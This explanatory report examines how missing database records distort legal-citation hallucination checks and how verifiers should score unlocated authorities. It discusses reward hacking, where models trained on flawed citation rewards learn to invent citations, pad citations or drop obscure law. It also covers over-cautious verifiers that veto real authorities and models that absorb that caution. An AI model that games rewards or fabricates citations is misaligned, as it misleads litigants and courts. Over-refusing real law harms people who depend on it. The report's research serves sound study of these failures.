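Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral's Pixtral Large, and Amazon's Nova Pro and Nova Lite each answered the same 100 questions about Ukrainian law. A quarter of the questions concerned civil law, and the rest covered criminal, administrative, labor, family, constitutional and military law. Ovcharov changed only the graph, keeping the 400 answers and the extraction software the same.

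The sparse snapshot had about 467,000 citation records. Readers of the first version could easily miss this, because its abstract described a graph of 502 million links.

On the sparse snapshot, Haiku scored highest at 0.855, followed by Pixtral Large (0.823), Nova Pro (0.822) and Nova Lite (0.791). On the dense snapshot, all four scored between 0.989 and 0.999, and their order changed. The dense graph contained 1,104 of the 1,108 pairs of code and article number that Ovcharov checked.

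Haiku's lead on the sparse snapshot also depended on the averaging method. In the first version's counts, 129 of Haiku's 483 citations (26.7%) had no match, the highest share of the four models. Haiku still came first because the score weights every answer equally, however many citations it contains.

### Why rarely cited provisions disappear first

Suppose each citation record has the same chance, p, of being in the collection, and courts have cited a provision k times. The provision is missing from the graph only if all k records are missing, which has probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that the graph contains it is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

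The sparse snapshot had roughly 0.1% of the 502 million links. The table shows the formula's results for that share and for two larger ones.

| Times courts have cited the provision | 0.1% of records collected | 2% collected | 10% collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 18.3% | 65.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 86.7% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

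If the graph draws on 0.1% of the records, an article that courts have cited 100 times has less than a one in ten chance of appearing in it. A model that correctly cites the article will usually seem to have made it up.

The effect is large because courts cite a few provisions constantly and most others rarely. Ovcharov found that just 6,168 provisions account for 73.1% of all citations. The Criminal Code's article on theft appears in 3.3 million decisions, so even a very sparse collection is practically certain to include it.

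Citation frequency also helps explain the differences between subjects. Every model scored 1.00 on constitutional law, because courts cite the Constitution so often, while Nova Pro scored 0.49 on labor law and 0.46 on family law. The first version gave legal reasons for such results, such as that Article 42 of the Criminal Procedure Code, on the rights of suspects, was missing because courts prefer to cite the more specific articles on detention.

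Ovcharov now says the results were easy to believe because a fluent legal explanation was available for each. The overall rate also resembled the 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues had reported for American legal AI tools. That was a poor comparison, because their figure is the share of responses with a false citation, while his is based on the share of citations.

To test whether coverage alone could produce the low scores, Ovcharov drew random samples of different sizes from the dense graph and rescored the answers against each one. A sample with as many records as the sparse snapshot reproduced the original scores to within 0.018. The sampling used no information about the models, so this is strong evidence that missing records caused the low scores.

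All four models' scores came within 0.05 of their final values once a sample had about 9.6 million records, roughly 20 times as many as the sparse snapshot. Coming within 0.02 took about 54 million records. These thresholds are specific to Ukraine's register and these questions. They also depend on records going missing at random, whereas a real collection may lack whole courts or years, a kind of gap Ovcharov has not tested.

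The formula does not directly apply to CourtListener, where the lookup can fail every time for a frequently cited case if lawyers cite it by its Westlaw or Lexis number.

### Were the flagged citations real?

Ovcharov checked the flagged citations from a fifth system, LEX Chat, against a database of legislation. His company sells LEX Chat, which retrieves court decisions and legislation before it answers. All 54 distinct citations that the sparse graph had flagged as hallucinated were real.

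Missing records nearly distorted the check as well as the score. At first, Ovcharov could confirm only 32 of the citations in the legislation database, because it lacked the Family Code and the Labor Code. After adding them, he confirmed the other 22. If he had stopped after the first search, the check would have seemed to prove independently that those 22 citations were fabricated.

The first version presented this result as a strength, calling the score conservative because it raised false alarms but would supposedly catch every fabricated citation. But a lawyer who investigated all 54 flags would have found nothing wrong, and checking only flagged citations cannot show whether the graph failed to flag any fabricated ones.

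The dense graph flagged only four citations from the other models. Two were fabricated, with article numbers higher than the last article in the code. One was real, and Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, so either 50% or 75% of the flags were right. He describes a dense graph as a high-precision detector of fabricated article numbers, but four flags are too few to support that.

The dense graph can also wrongly accept citations. The Ukrainian Constitution has 161 articles, but the graph includes constitutional article numbers outside that range, apparently because the software misread some decisions. An invented citation to one of those articles would pass the check. Ovcharov therefore says the true number of fabrications is at least four, but he confirmed only two, so two is the safer minimum.

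### Could the score rank the models?

Ovcharov used bootstrapping to test whether the differences between the models could be due to chance. He repeatedly drew 100 questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the scores. If one model is clearly better, it should stay ahead in nearly every draw. No difference between two models met the usual 95% standard at any graph size.

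A rough calculation shows why the sparse snapshot could not separate the models. Within a subject, the scores for individual answers often had a standard deviation of around 0.3. With 100 questions, the difference between two models' averages would then have a margin of error of about 0.08, if the two sets of answers were independent. The gap between the best model, Haiku, and the worst, Nova Lite, was only 0.064.

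The scores vary much less with the dense graph, but the four models had only four flagged citations in total, which leaves almost nothing to compare.

LEX Chat's lead on the sparse snapshot was also doubtful. It scored 0.873, higher than any other system, but 21 of its 100 answers contained no citation that the software could extract, and the paper's definition gives such answers a perfect score. If the published averages follow that definition, LEX Chat averaged about 0.84 on the answers that did cite something, slightly below Haiku's 0.85. LEX Chat also searched the same register that supplied the graph, which gave it an advantage in citing provisions that the graph contained.

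Ovcharov concludes that no level of coverage makes this kind of score both valid and able to tell systems apart. This holds for these four models and 100 questions but is too strong as a general rule. A model that invented one article number in ten would stand out clearly when scored against a dense graph. He also accepts that a larger set of questions could eventually confirm a difference as small as 0.008.

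### Training a model to prefer real citations

Ovcharov also trained a model to tell correct citations from altered ones, using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred text more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the model. Software built the pairs automatically in this case, although people often choose the preferred text.

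The software took 2,244 court decisions, each with at least three citations, and made one pair from each. The preferred text had the court's own citation, and the rejected text had one of four changes:

- a different article of the same code
- the same article number in a different code
- an article number between 9000 and 9999, which no Ukrainian code has
- a law that did not yet exist at the time of the decision

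After training, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, preferred the correct text in an average of 99.7% of the 224 validation pairs over three runs. Missing records did not cause false positives in this experiment because the preferred citation always came from a court.

The high accuracy is weak evidence of legal knowledge, because the errors were too easy to spot. Both texts in a pair came from the same template and differed in a single citation. In about a quarter of the pairs, the model could spot the error by rejecting a number in the 9000s. In another half of the pairs, the wrong code did not fit the surrounding text. This half includes the supposed date errors, because the software actually made them the same way as the wrong-code errors.

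Accuracy passed 95% by step 30 of 339, which fits the view that the model had learned a shortcut. But Ovcharov does not explain how the model also solved nearly all the pairs with a different article of the same code, which should have been harder. A better test would use neighboring articles on similar subjects, or articles that parliament had already repealed.

The experiment also did not test whether the trained model invents fewer citations when it writes its own answers, which is a different task from choosing between two prepared texts. Ovcharov nevertheless called the graph "an effective algorithmic substitute for human oversight" in the first version, but has since withdrawn that claim.

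Ovcharov found a similar problem in tests where models classify court decisions. In his later work on five other countries, a simple keyword search identified the type of Dutch legal document with 96% accuracy, because the text often contained the answer. When he hid the words that gave the answer, one model's accuracy fell from 100% to 52%.

### How reliable is the study?

The main finding comes from one author who runs a legal AI company. His commercial interest is a weak reason to doubt it, because the revised paper undermines a result that favored his product. The paper's errors are a bigger concern. The first version reported training a model more than twice as large as the one now reported, with 98.5% accuracy, and the correction states that "No run with those settings exists." The new figures match the training logs, but the paper doesn't explain where the old settings came from.

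Nobody can fully repeat the comparison, because a routine update overwrote the sparse snapshot's records ten weeks after the evaluation, leaving only its scores. Ovcharov has released the answers, the code and the list of provisions in the dense graph, so others can check that half of the comparison. The random samples produced nearly the same scores as the sparse snapshot, which makes the sparse results more credible.

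The study covers only 16 codes and the Constitution. The software did not extract citations to other laws by name, so a model could have invented any number of those without losing points. The low fabrication rate therefore applies to article numbers in the main codes, which models may know better than less prominent laws.

Ovcharov expects missing records to distort results more in countries that rely on case law, because databases of cases are less complete than databases of statutes. That is plausible, and in the LePhantomCite tests AI agents wrongly reported many real American cases as fabricated. But he has not measured the effect, and nobody seems to have repeated his comparison using a case-law database.

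### Subtracting the errors that came before AI

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. Because of missing records, some real references had always failed to match, so the study measured the failure rate before language models became common and counted only the later increase as hallucination.

By August 2025, the increase was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a collection of peer-reviewed papers, and 1.91% in SSRN, a collection of working papers. The first search had failed to match 4.9% of all references, so counting every unmatched reference as invented would have greatly overstated the hallucination rate. Gaps in coverage were not the only cause of these failures, many of which came from non-academic sources and badly extracted titles.

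Smaller studies can check flagged citations by hand. *GhostCite* (2026) had independent reviewers double-check each one, since some could be real but poorly indexed. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which examines research on computing education, counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated searches fail to find it and some of its details are demonstrably false.

A legal study could apply the subtraction method to court filings. If CourtListener's lookup failed for 13% of the distinct citations in recent appeals briefs, compared with 10.2% in the older briefs behind LePhantomCite, the increase would be about three percentage points. But this estimate would be too high if recent briefs cite more decisions from years for which CourtListener lacks many citation numbers. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing only citations to decisions from the same years and running the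 old and new briefs through the same version of the archive.

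## How should a verifier score an authority it cannot find?

A failed lookup usually isn't enough to show that a citation is fabricated, so the verifier should answer "cannot tell" until it has more evidence. A developer who turns verdicts into training rewards still has to give "cannot tell" a score. Scoring it as false teaches the model to avoid obscure law, while ignoring it lets the model invent citations without penalty. Human review avoids both problems but costs too much to use on every citation.

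That comparison rests on argument. Nobody seems to have trained the same legal model under different rules for unlocated citations and compared the results.

### What a failed lookup shows

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an unlocated citation is fabricated. Let f be the share of all citations that are fabricated and m the share of real citations that the lookup misses. If the lookup never finds a fabricated citation, then:

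P(fabricated, given unlocated) = f ÷ (f + (1 − f) × m)

The studies by Liu and colleagues report a miss rate of 10.2% for citations in appeals briefs, and fabrication rates of 6.57% for GPT-5.1 and 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release. At the higher fabrication rate, about 66 of every 1,000 citations are fabricated, and the lookup also misses about 95 of the 934 real ones. Fabricated citations therefore make up 41% of the 161 that the lookup does not find. At the lower rate, they make up 12 of 113, or about 11%.

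A checker that labeled every citation it couldn't find as fabricated would therefore be wrong more often than right at either rate. An unlocated citation would be more likely to be fabricated than real only if fabrications made up more than about 9.3% of all citations.

The 10.2% comes from briefs that lawyers wrote before 2022, while the other two rates come from answers written by language models, which may cite cases that are easier or harder to find. The formula also assumes that a verifier will fail to find every fabricated citation. But Liu and colleagues counted a citation as fabricated if its name and number belonged to different cases, and looking up such a number would turn up a real decision. If half of the fabrications were of this kind, the 41% would fall to about 26%.

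The miss rate matters a great deal, and it depends on the type of citation and on how hard the verifier looks:

| Share of real citations missed | Probability of fabrication if 1.23% are fabricated | Probability if 6.57% are fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (optimistic figure for published decisions) | 93% | 99% |
| 7.1% (CourtListener, then a wider search) | 15% | 50% |
| 10.2% (CourtListener alone, appeals briefs) | 11% | 41% |
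| 100% (numbers the archive never recognizes) | 1.23% | 6.57% |

The first row uses Free Law Project's claim to hold more than 99.9% of published precedents and assumes that the lookup can match all of their citation numbers. The second assumes that a wider search recovers the same share of real citations as GPT-5 did when it verified 40 of 132 by other means. In the last row, the lookup fails for real and invented citations alike, so a failure is no evidence of whether a citation is real.

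If a false accusation is k times as bad as a missed fabrication, the verifier should call a citation fabricated only if the probability of fabrication exceeds k ÷ (1 + k). The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and 83% if a false accusation is five times as bad. When the verifier cannot find a citation, the probability of fabrication may exceed 83% if the citation is to a printed reporter, but will not if it is a Westlaw number.

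Failure to find an authority also becomes weaker evidence of fabrication as a model improves. If half of a model's citations are fabricated, one that the verifier cannot find has a 91% chance of being fabricated. Once training has cut the fabrication rate to 1%, that chance falls to 9%, so a penalty for citations the verifier cannot find would fall mostly on real authorities.

### Four scoring rules

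Suppose a verifier scores a citation +1 if it confirms it and −1 if it shows it to be false, and an answer's reward is the average of its citations' scores. The developer could treat a citation the verifier cannot find in four ways: count it as false (−1), count it as neutral (0), leave it out of the average, or have a person check whether it is real.

The table shows the expected reward for three answers. Each answer cites a famous case, which the verifier always finds. The second answer adds a real unpublished ruling that the verifier finds half the time, and the third adds an invented citation that matches nothing.

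| Unlocated citation | Famous case only | Plus real unpublished ruling | Plus invented citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as false | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Counts as neutral | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Drops out of the average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Goes to a reviewer | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These figures are calculated from the assumptions, not measured in an experiment. They show which answers a model would learn to prefer if it responded only to this reward.

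Counting citations the verifier cannot find as false discourages a model from inventing them, but it also halves the reward for adding a real unpublished ruling, so the model scores highest by citing only the famous case. Where no famous case exists, it may score highest by citing nothing. If answers without citations score 0, citing a ruling raises the model's expected score only if the verifier finds rulings of that kind more than half the time.

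The common training method GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) can make this penalty severe. It samples several answers to the same question and compares each with the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the only authority on a question is an unpublished ruling that the verifier cannot find. One of eight answers cites it and scores −1, while the other seven cite nothing and score 0. The group average is −0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the answer with the right authority has an advantage of about −2.6 and the others have about +0.4. Training therefore makes the answer with the right authority less likely and the answers that cite nothing more likely. Under the neutral rule, all eight would score 0, and the model would learn nothing from the question.

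The neutral rule penalizes real law less, but its effect on invention depends on whether the developer averages the scores or adds them up. An invented citation still lowers the reward if the scores are averaged. If they are added, the citation leaves the reward unchanged, and even a small bonus elsewhere for looking well supported would then reward the model for inventing one.

Leaving unlocated citations out of the average has the same weakness whenever the answer also cites an authority the verifier can find. If all of an answer's citations are unlocated, there is nothing to average and the developer has to choose a default score. A generous default would be a serious mistake, because a model could earn it by inventing every citation in a form that nobody can look up.

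Scoring each unlocated citation at its expected value can give the model a reason to invent more. If the probability that such a citation is fabricated is p, its expected value is 1 − 2p, or about +0.18 when p is 41%. A real ruling and an invented one would both get this positive score. Even if the developer kept updating p, inventing a citation would score better than citing nothing until p reached 50%. At a 10.2% miss rate, that happens when 9.3% of all citations are fabricated.

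Only a reviewer can distinguish real citations from fabricated ones when the verifier cannot locate them. By the estimate used earlier for PACER fees, a million short training examples would contain about 353,000 unlocated citations. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take more than 29,000 hours. A developer could instead review a random tenth, multiply those scores by ten and give the rest zero. The expected rewards would stay the same, but individual rewards would vary much more and training could become less stable. The reviewer also needs better sources than the verifier had, or the review will only repeat the failed search.

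A sensible compromise is to score a missing authority by the type of citation. If the verifier cannot find a citation to a printed reporter after a second search, it can count the citation as false, because the archive should have it. It should count a Westlaw, Lexis or docket number it cannot find as neutral, unless the citation falls into the reviewed sample.

### Rewards that developers have tried

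Several groups have trained legal models with rewards for citations. If the reward checks citations against a fixed set of texts, a citation to real law outside that set scores no higher than one to invented law.

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, trained small open models on Chinese and American legal material. One of their six auxiliary rewards measures the share of an answer's cited statutes that match a reference database. A real statute missing from the database therefore lowers the score as much as an invented one. An answer that cites no statutes scores zero, so the model at least cannot gain by leaving citations out.

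Hu and colleagues use one auxiliary reward at a time and drop it when it stops improving results on a separate set of development questions. The statute reward helped at first and then plateaued, so the training program restored the best version of the model so far and moved on to the next reward. This could also limit the damage from gaps in a database, because the model does not train against them indefinitely. The whole reinforcement stage raised the score of their main model, based on Qwen3-8B, for applying the right legal provisions from 0.667 to 0.689, but that gain does not isolate the contribution of the statute reward.

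*Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* has a narrower test.

The Thai researchers (2025) put the sections of law retrieved by a search into the prompt and give the model a reward of up to 0.5 for citing only those sections. If it passes that check, it can earn up to 1.0 more for citing the correct ones. A model that cites a correct section the search missed can therefore lose both rewards. The rule makes sense for keeping an answer close to its source documents, but it doesn't test whether the cited law exists.

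*Unilaw-R1* (2025) uses a second language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to grade the reasoning, partly on whether article numbers and their content match the official texts. If such a verifier relies on memory, it will probably be least reliable on provisions that rarely appeared in its training data, which again favors well-known law.

Rewarding citations without checking them is worse. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tested this in *Better Call Reward* by training Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the answer. Citations per answer rose from 0.056 to 0.609, but the share of answers that ended with the required "yes" or "no" fell from 90% to 10.9%. Overall accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%.

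The 256-token limit may explain the collapse. The reward favored answers longer than the limit, so the software may have cut many of them off before the final line. Sahoo and Shenk ran the training only once and did not repeat the test with a higher limit. The rise in citations is clearer, though it does not show how many were fabricated. In a smaller set of answers, Sahoo and Shenk found 12 case names that all looked plausible in form, but five were the same name, *Boxx v. Long*.

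Sahoo and Shenk propose rewarding a model only for citations that lead to a case in a database, but they have not tested this. It would remove the reward for inventing cases, but it would also give no reward for citing a real ruling that the database lacks, so training would still favor well-known law.

Ovcharov's preference training avoided this problem because its preferred citations all came from courts, but a reward for new answers has to score citations that nobody has checked in advance.

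None of these experiments measured whether training made a model avoid obscure law. A researcher could test this by comparing how often other courts had cited the cases the model chose before training and those it chose after. The researcher could also have a person check the model's Westlaw and Lexis numbers.

### Keeping "unverifiable" apart from "fabricated"

In a pre-registered study, whose hypotheses and methods were on record before the data existed, Naboulsi classified a legal citation as unverifiable if CourtListener could not match it. Treating unmatched citations as fabrications would have mislabeled real federal opinions that the academic indexes do not cover.

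The study also excluded state courts because CourtListener's coverage of unreported state decisions is incomplete. A third of the 900 questions asked for sources that were not supposed to exist, and a real state case missing from CourtListener could have answered one of them.

Twelve versions of open language models produced 40,840 citations on law, science and medicine. The first round of database checks confirmed 21.7% as real, labeled 42.9% as fabricated and left 35.4% unverifiable. On a sample of 50 citations that a person had labeled without seeing the results, the checks matched the person's labels only 46% of the time.

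A second judge, a language model with web search, then examined every citation that the databases had not confirmed. Agreement rose to 96%, but always answering "real" would have scored 88% on that sample. On a harder sample of 150, the two stages together scored 71.9% after weighting, compared with 54.6% for always answering "real". Of 60 citations in that sample that the judge had called fabricated, 12 were not. Naboulsi did all the labeling, so no one else checked the difficult cases.

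Without the second search, the study would have lost most of its legal answers. The main analysis left out any answer whose citations were all unverifiable. For legal answers, this exclusion rate ranged from 63.9% to 90.7% before the second judge's search and from 2.1% to 5.1% after it. Leaving out unlocated citations is therefore much safer once another search has resolved most of them. Naboulsi also repeated the analysis counting the remaining unverifiable citations as fabricated, and the conclusions did not change.

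The judge may have been too lenient with legal citations. It could not use CourtListener, and it decided nearly half of them after a single lookup, marking 90% of those as real. One web search can confirm that a case exists without confirming that the citation number belongs to it.

The study's clearest result is that answers more often contain fabricated citations when the prompt asks for citations. Among models that had gone through post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, an estimated 34.2% of answers to a plain question contained at least one fabricated citation. The figure rose to 73.7% when the prompt asked for at least two citations, but only to about 45% when it asked for a longer answer without mentioning citations. Part of the increase occurs because an answer with more citations has more chances to include a false one.

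Three raw models fabricated less when asked for citations, mainly because they mostly stopped citing. A fourth, which Naboulsi added later, fabricated more. Telling models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation also reduced the share of answers containing a citation, from 67.7% with the plain question to 31.9%. This shows that a prompt can make models cite less, but not that a training reward would do the same.

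Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model that used only surface features, such as the number of citations and how plausible the authors' names looked. It ranked the post-trained answers above the raw models' answers 85.8% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, that figure fell to 51.6%, close to chance. A reward that counts citations without checking them would therefore have favored the models that fabricated more.

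The study did not vary the reward during training, so it cannot show that any reward caused the fabrication. The post-trained models may have been better at following the instruction to cite something.

### Choosing the nearest authority

Missing law can also lead a verifier to accept the wrong authority. If a database lacks the ruling a brief relies on, a search may still return similar rulings, and a language model may treat the closest one as a match.

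In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested this tendency with CaseHOLD, a dataset of passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites a case but hides its holding (what the court decided), which the model has to pick from five candidates. Demir used the 5,314 test passages, added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 passages replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

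The test compared six ordinary language models with four "decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing text. The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | 78.4% |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 41.0% | 9.5% | 73.6% |
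| pplx-decider (decision model) | 56.5% | 1.8% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% | 50.1% |

Even Jev, the most cautious model, picked a wrong holding in nearly a third of the passages where none was right. It also abstained on more than a quarter of the passages that did have a correct answer. Gemini abstained almost as often as Jev when the correct holding was missing, but rarely when it was present, so a model can avoid many wrong citations without abstaining on many answerable passages.

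Accuracy counts a wrong citation and an unnecessary abstention equally, but a wrong citation can end up in a court filing, while an unnecessary abstention only makes someone look up the citation. Demir therefore scores a system by k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews, where k is how many times worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. Nobody has measured k for legal research, and it surely differs between a first draft and a final brief.

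Combining two models can reduce wrong citations. On Demir's held-out test data, Gemini alone cited a wrong holding in 18.4% of passages and sent 3.0% to unnecessary review. When the system accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell to 9.4% and unnecessary reviews rose to 12.7%. By Demir's formula, the combination is better if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review, and most lawyers would probably put the ratio far higher.

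Demir also trained Qwen3-8B to match Jev's probabilities, without showing it any correct answers. The trained model picked a wrong holding in 31.2% of the passages with no right holding and abstained in 24.6% of the passages that had one, almost the same rates as Jev. A version trained on the correct answers abstained in only 7.2% of the passages with a right holding, but picked a wrong one in 38.1% of the passages without. A model can therefore learn a verifier's excessive caution along with its skill. It could probably learn a verifier's distrust of unpublished law in the same way, though Demir did not test that.

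The experiment covers only one kind of missing authority, because each passage still came with five real holdings to choose from. A search for a missing ruling may instead return nothing, or a decision from the wrong court. The experiment does show that a verifier needs an explicit "none of these" option and that many language models will underuse it.

### Should a verifier block what it cannot find?

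A stricter policy is to reject every answer that relies on a case outside the database. In *Falkor-IRAC*, Bose (2026) built a system for Indian law that does this. Its database is a graph that links cases to the statutes they apply and to the earlier cases they follow or overrule. A language model drafts an answer, and a separate program looks up each cited case in the graph. If a case is missing, the model gets two chances to revise the answer. If a case is still missing after that, the system declines to answer.

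Bose tested the checking program on a graph of 51 Supreme Court judgments. The program accepted the names of eight real cases in the graph and rejected two invented ones, and Bose reports a false positive rate of zero. But the test did not include a real case outside the graph, the only kind of real case the check is designed to reject. The results also show little about the full system's value, because seven of ten questions timed out on an ordinary computer. Of the other three, the system answered one with verified citations and abstained on two.

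There is a good case for the veto. Bose argues that a plausible legal answer that nobody can verify is worse than no answer, because someone may act on it. A softer penalty would still let some invented precedents through. The people Bose hopes to help include litigants without lawyers, such as someone who wants to know whether they can reapply for bail after a refusal. These litigants are poorly equipped to catch false citations, and courts have punished people for filing them. If the system declines to answer, litigants at least know to look elsewhere.

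The objection to a veto on authorities the verifier cannot find is that it also does harm, and more to some people than to others. A graph of famous judgments can be used to answer a question about a famous rule, but a person with unusual facts may depend on an unreported order. In the American appeals courts, the missing rulings disproportionately involve prisoners and people without lawyers. A veto would have protected them from a fake precedent, but it would also have kept them from using *Jones v. Gelb*, the pepper-spray ruling that was missing from the subscription databases.

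The veto is reasonable for answers that go straight to a person who cannot check them, as long as the refusal describes the gap correctly. Bose concedes that a case missing from the graph may still be good law, and says users are told that the system checked only its own collection. But the program's rejection message is worded less carefully: "Citations not found in graph. Possible hallucination." Bose's "hallucinated precedent rate" also counts every cited case outside the collection, including real ones.

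A graph of 51 judgments omits nearly every real Indian precedent, so a failed lookup barely changes the probability that a citation is fabricated. A developer who used failed lookups as negative examples would train the model to avoid almost all Indian case law.

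## How can an authority be proved when no open database has it?

The most direct way to prove an authority that no open database holds is to produce a copy. American courts usually make the person citing the authority supply one, since that person should already have read it. Developers of verifiers can require the same, but a language model can write a fake decision as easily as a fake citation, so someone also has to check that the copy is genuine.

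### Who has to supply the copy

Federal appeals Rule 32.1(b) requires a party that cites a federal opinion, order or judgment missing from publicly accessible databases to file a copy. The party must also serve the copy on the other parties, according to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces.

A lawyer citing *Jones v. Gelb*, the First Circuit's pepper-spray ruling, would have been wise to attach a copy, because Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law all lacked it. It is less clear whether the rule required this, because the ruling was on PACER and the rule does not specify whether a site that charges by the page is publicly accessible.

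The rule does little for people who cannot afford Westlaw, since its drafters counted Westlaw as publicly accessible. Some trial courts have a separate rule for them. In the federal court in Manhattan (S.D.N.Y.), *Local Civil Rule 7.2* requires lawyers to give an opponent who has no lawyer copies of any authorities they cite that are unpublished or available only in computer databases. On request, they must also supply any other such cases that the judge's decision relies on.

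The New York City Bar Association (2007) explained that, without such a rule, prisoners who could not read the other side's cases had to ask the court for more time and for an order to attach copies, which also took up the court's time. In an opinion hosted on FindLaw, the Second Circuit worried about the appearance of justice when people without lawyers cannot afford the cases behind a court's decision. Even with the rule, a petitioner in 2012 had to write to the judge to get unreported decisions that the court itself had cited, and Koeltl (2012), in *Carbone v. Cunningham*, ordered the opposing side to send them.

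Sending copies is little burden for a lawyer, because she should already have the text. But the Manhattan rule requires her to send them only to the person without a lawyer, not to the court or other counsel, so a verifier that works from the court's file would not have them.

Newer proposals would make the person who signs a filing responsible for its citations. Texas has proposed that signers vouch that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated, and the State Bar of California has proposed a duty to verify that authorities exist, according to Demir. Such rules may make lawyers more careful, but they do not give anyone a copy of an authority that no open database has.

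### What judges do when they cannot find a case

The standard example is *Mata v. Avianca*, which Judge P. Kevin Castel decided in 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline because a serving cart struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. His lawyers replied on March 1, 2023, citing decisions that one of them, Steven Schwartz, had obtained from ChatGPT.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases. The judge searched too, without success, and ordered Mata's lawyers to file copies of nine decisions. Schwartz later testified about what he had thought when Avianca raised the problem: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get."

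Those explanations are sensible for a missing trial ruling, but they hardly work for a case cited to a printed reporter, as six of the nine were. Castel remarked that nobody had explained how a case supposedly published in the *Federal Reporter* could be impossible to find.

The lawyers then filed what they presented as copies or excerpts of eight of the nine decisions, saying that the texts might be incomplete because they came from an "online database". One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). Castel found several problems with it:

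- The page in the *Federal Reporter* belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different court.
- The docket number, 18-13694, belongs to a case between a man named George Cornea and the U.S. Attorney General.
- The Eleventh Circuit's clerk confirmed that the decision was not authentic and that no party named Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010.
- The opinion starts as a claim over one man's death, turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and stops without a conclusion.

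The lawyers took ten weeks after Avianca's warning to start telling the truth. They were sanctioned for more than the original mistake, since Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted it promptly. The fine was $5,000, according to 404 Media's *Lawyers Caught Citing AI Hallucinated Cases Call It a Cautionary Tale*.

Sometimes asking for copies is enough to settle whether an authority exists. In an Australian criminal case recorded in the AI Incident Database, the judge's associates could not find several cited decisions and asked the defense lawyers for copies. The lawyers admitted that the cases did not exist.

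Other lawyers refuse to answer. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that in 2026 the Sixth Circuit asked two lawyers how they had checked their citations, and they replied that the order was void because no judge had signed it. They had cited *Berg v. Knox County* with a Westlaw number that produced no result. According to LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), the court left typing errors and sloppy citations out of its findings.

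A federal judge in Oregon made a similar distinction, according to ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame*. He called one citation "totally fake" and another "almost real", because a case with the second citation's name existed but came from a state court.

Judges also want opponents to help check citations. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* quotes *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, in which the court said it expected all parties to point out citation errors. That spreads the work, but an opponent without a subscription can report only that a free search found nothing.

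### Have courts mistaken real cases for fakes?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known count of court decisions that deal with AI-invented citations and similar errors. His tracker listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December (eDiscovery Today, 2025, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*). By November 23, 2026, it had 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people without lawyers, but more than 800 involve lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

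Quarterly case counts for 2026 seem to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. He may be right, but the recent counts could still rise if cases are added late. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the total leaves 944 older ones, about 250 more than the tracker held in mid-December 2025. Some of those 250 date from the last two weeks of that year, but others probably took months to reach the list.

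Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 cases in an earlier count involved a real authority that did not support the claim, a problem unrelated to missing law.

The tracker also includes cases in which nobody proved a fabrication. In the bankruptcy case *In re Pamela Williams*, a Georgia court could not locate a decision and said that the citation appeared incorrect and might be an AI hallucination. Charlotin lists it under fabricated case law. Lee (2026) warns that the 100 entries in the *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* include suspected and disputed errors as well as confirmed ones. A developer would need to read the decisions before using either list as training data.

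There seems to be no well-documented incident in which a court or an opponent called a real decision fabricated because a database lacked it. The known false positives come from tests. For example, a commercial checker rejected real Westlaw citations, and AI agents rejected up to 87 of 132.

The lack of court examples is somewhat reassuring, because judges can search Westlaw and ask for a copy before they punish anyone. But such mistakes would be hard to spot. The dispute ends once a lawyer produces the missing decision, and there may be no written ruling. If a prisoner cannot produce a real decision, the record will look the same as if he had made it up.

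### A search in six stages

Suppose a brief says that a jury may find pepper spray excessive even if the prisoner was not seriously injured, and cites *Jones v. Gelb*, No. 15-1680 (1st Cir. Mar. 23, 2017). Suppose too that the databases are as McAlister found them and that nobody has shared the ruling on CourtListener. A verifier could search in this order and stop when it has the text.

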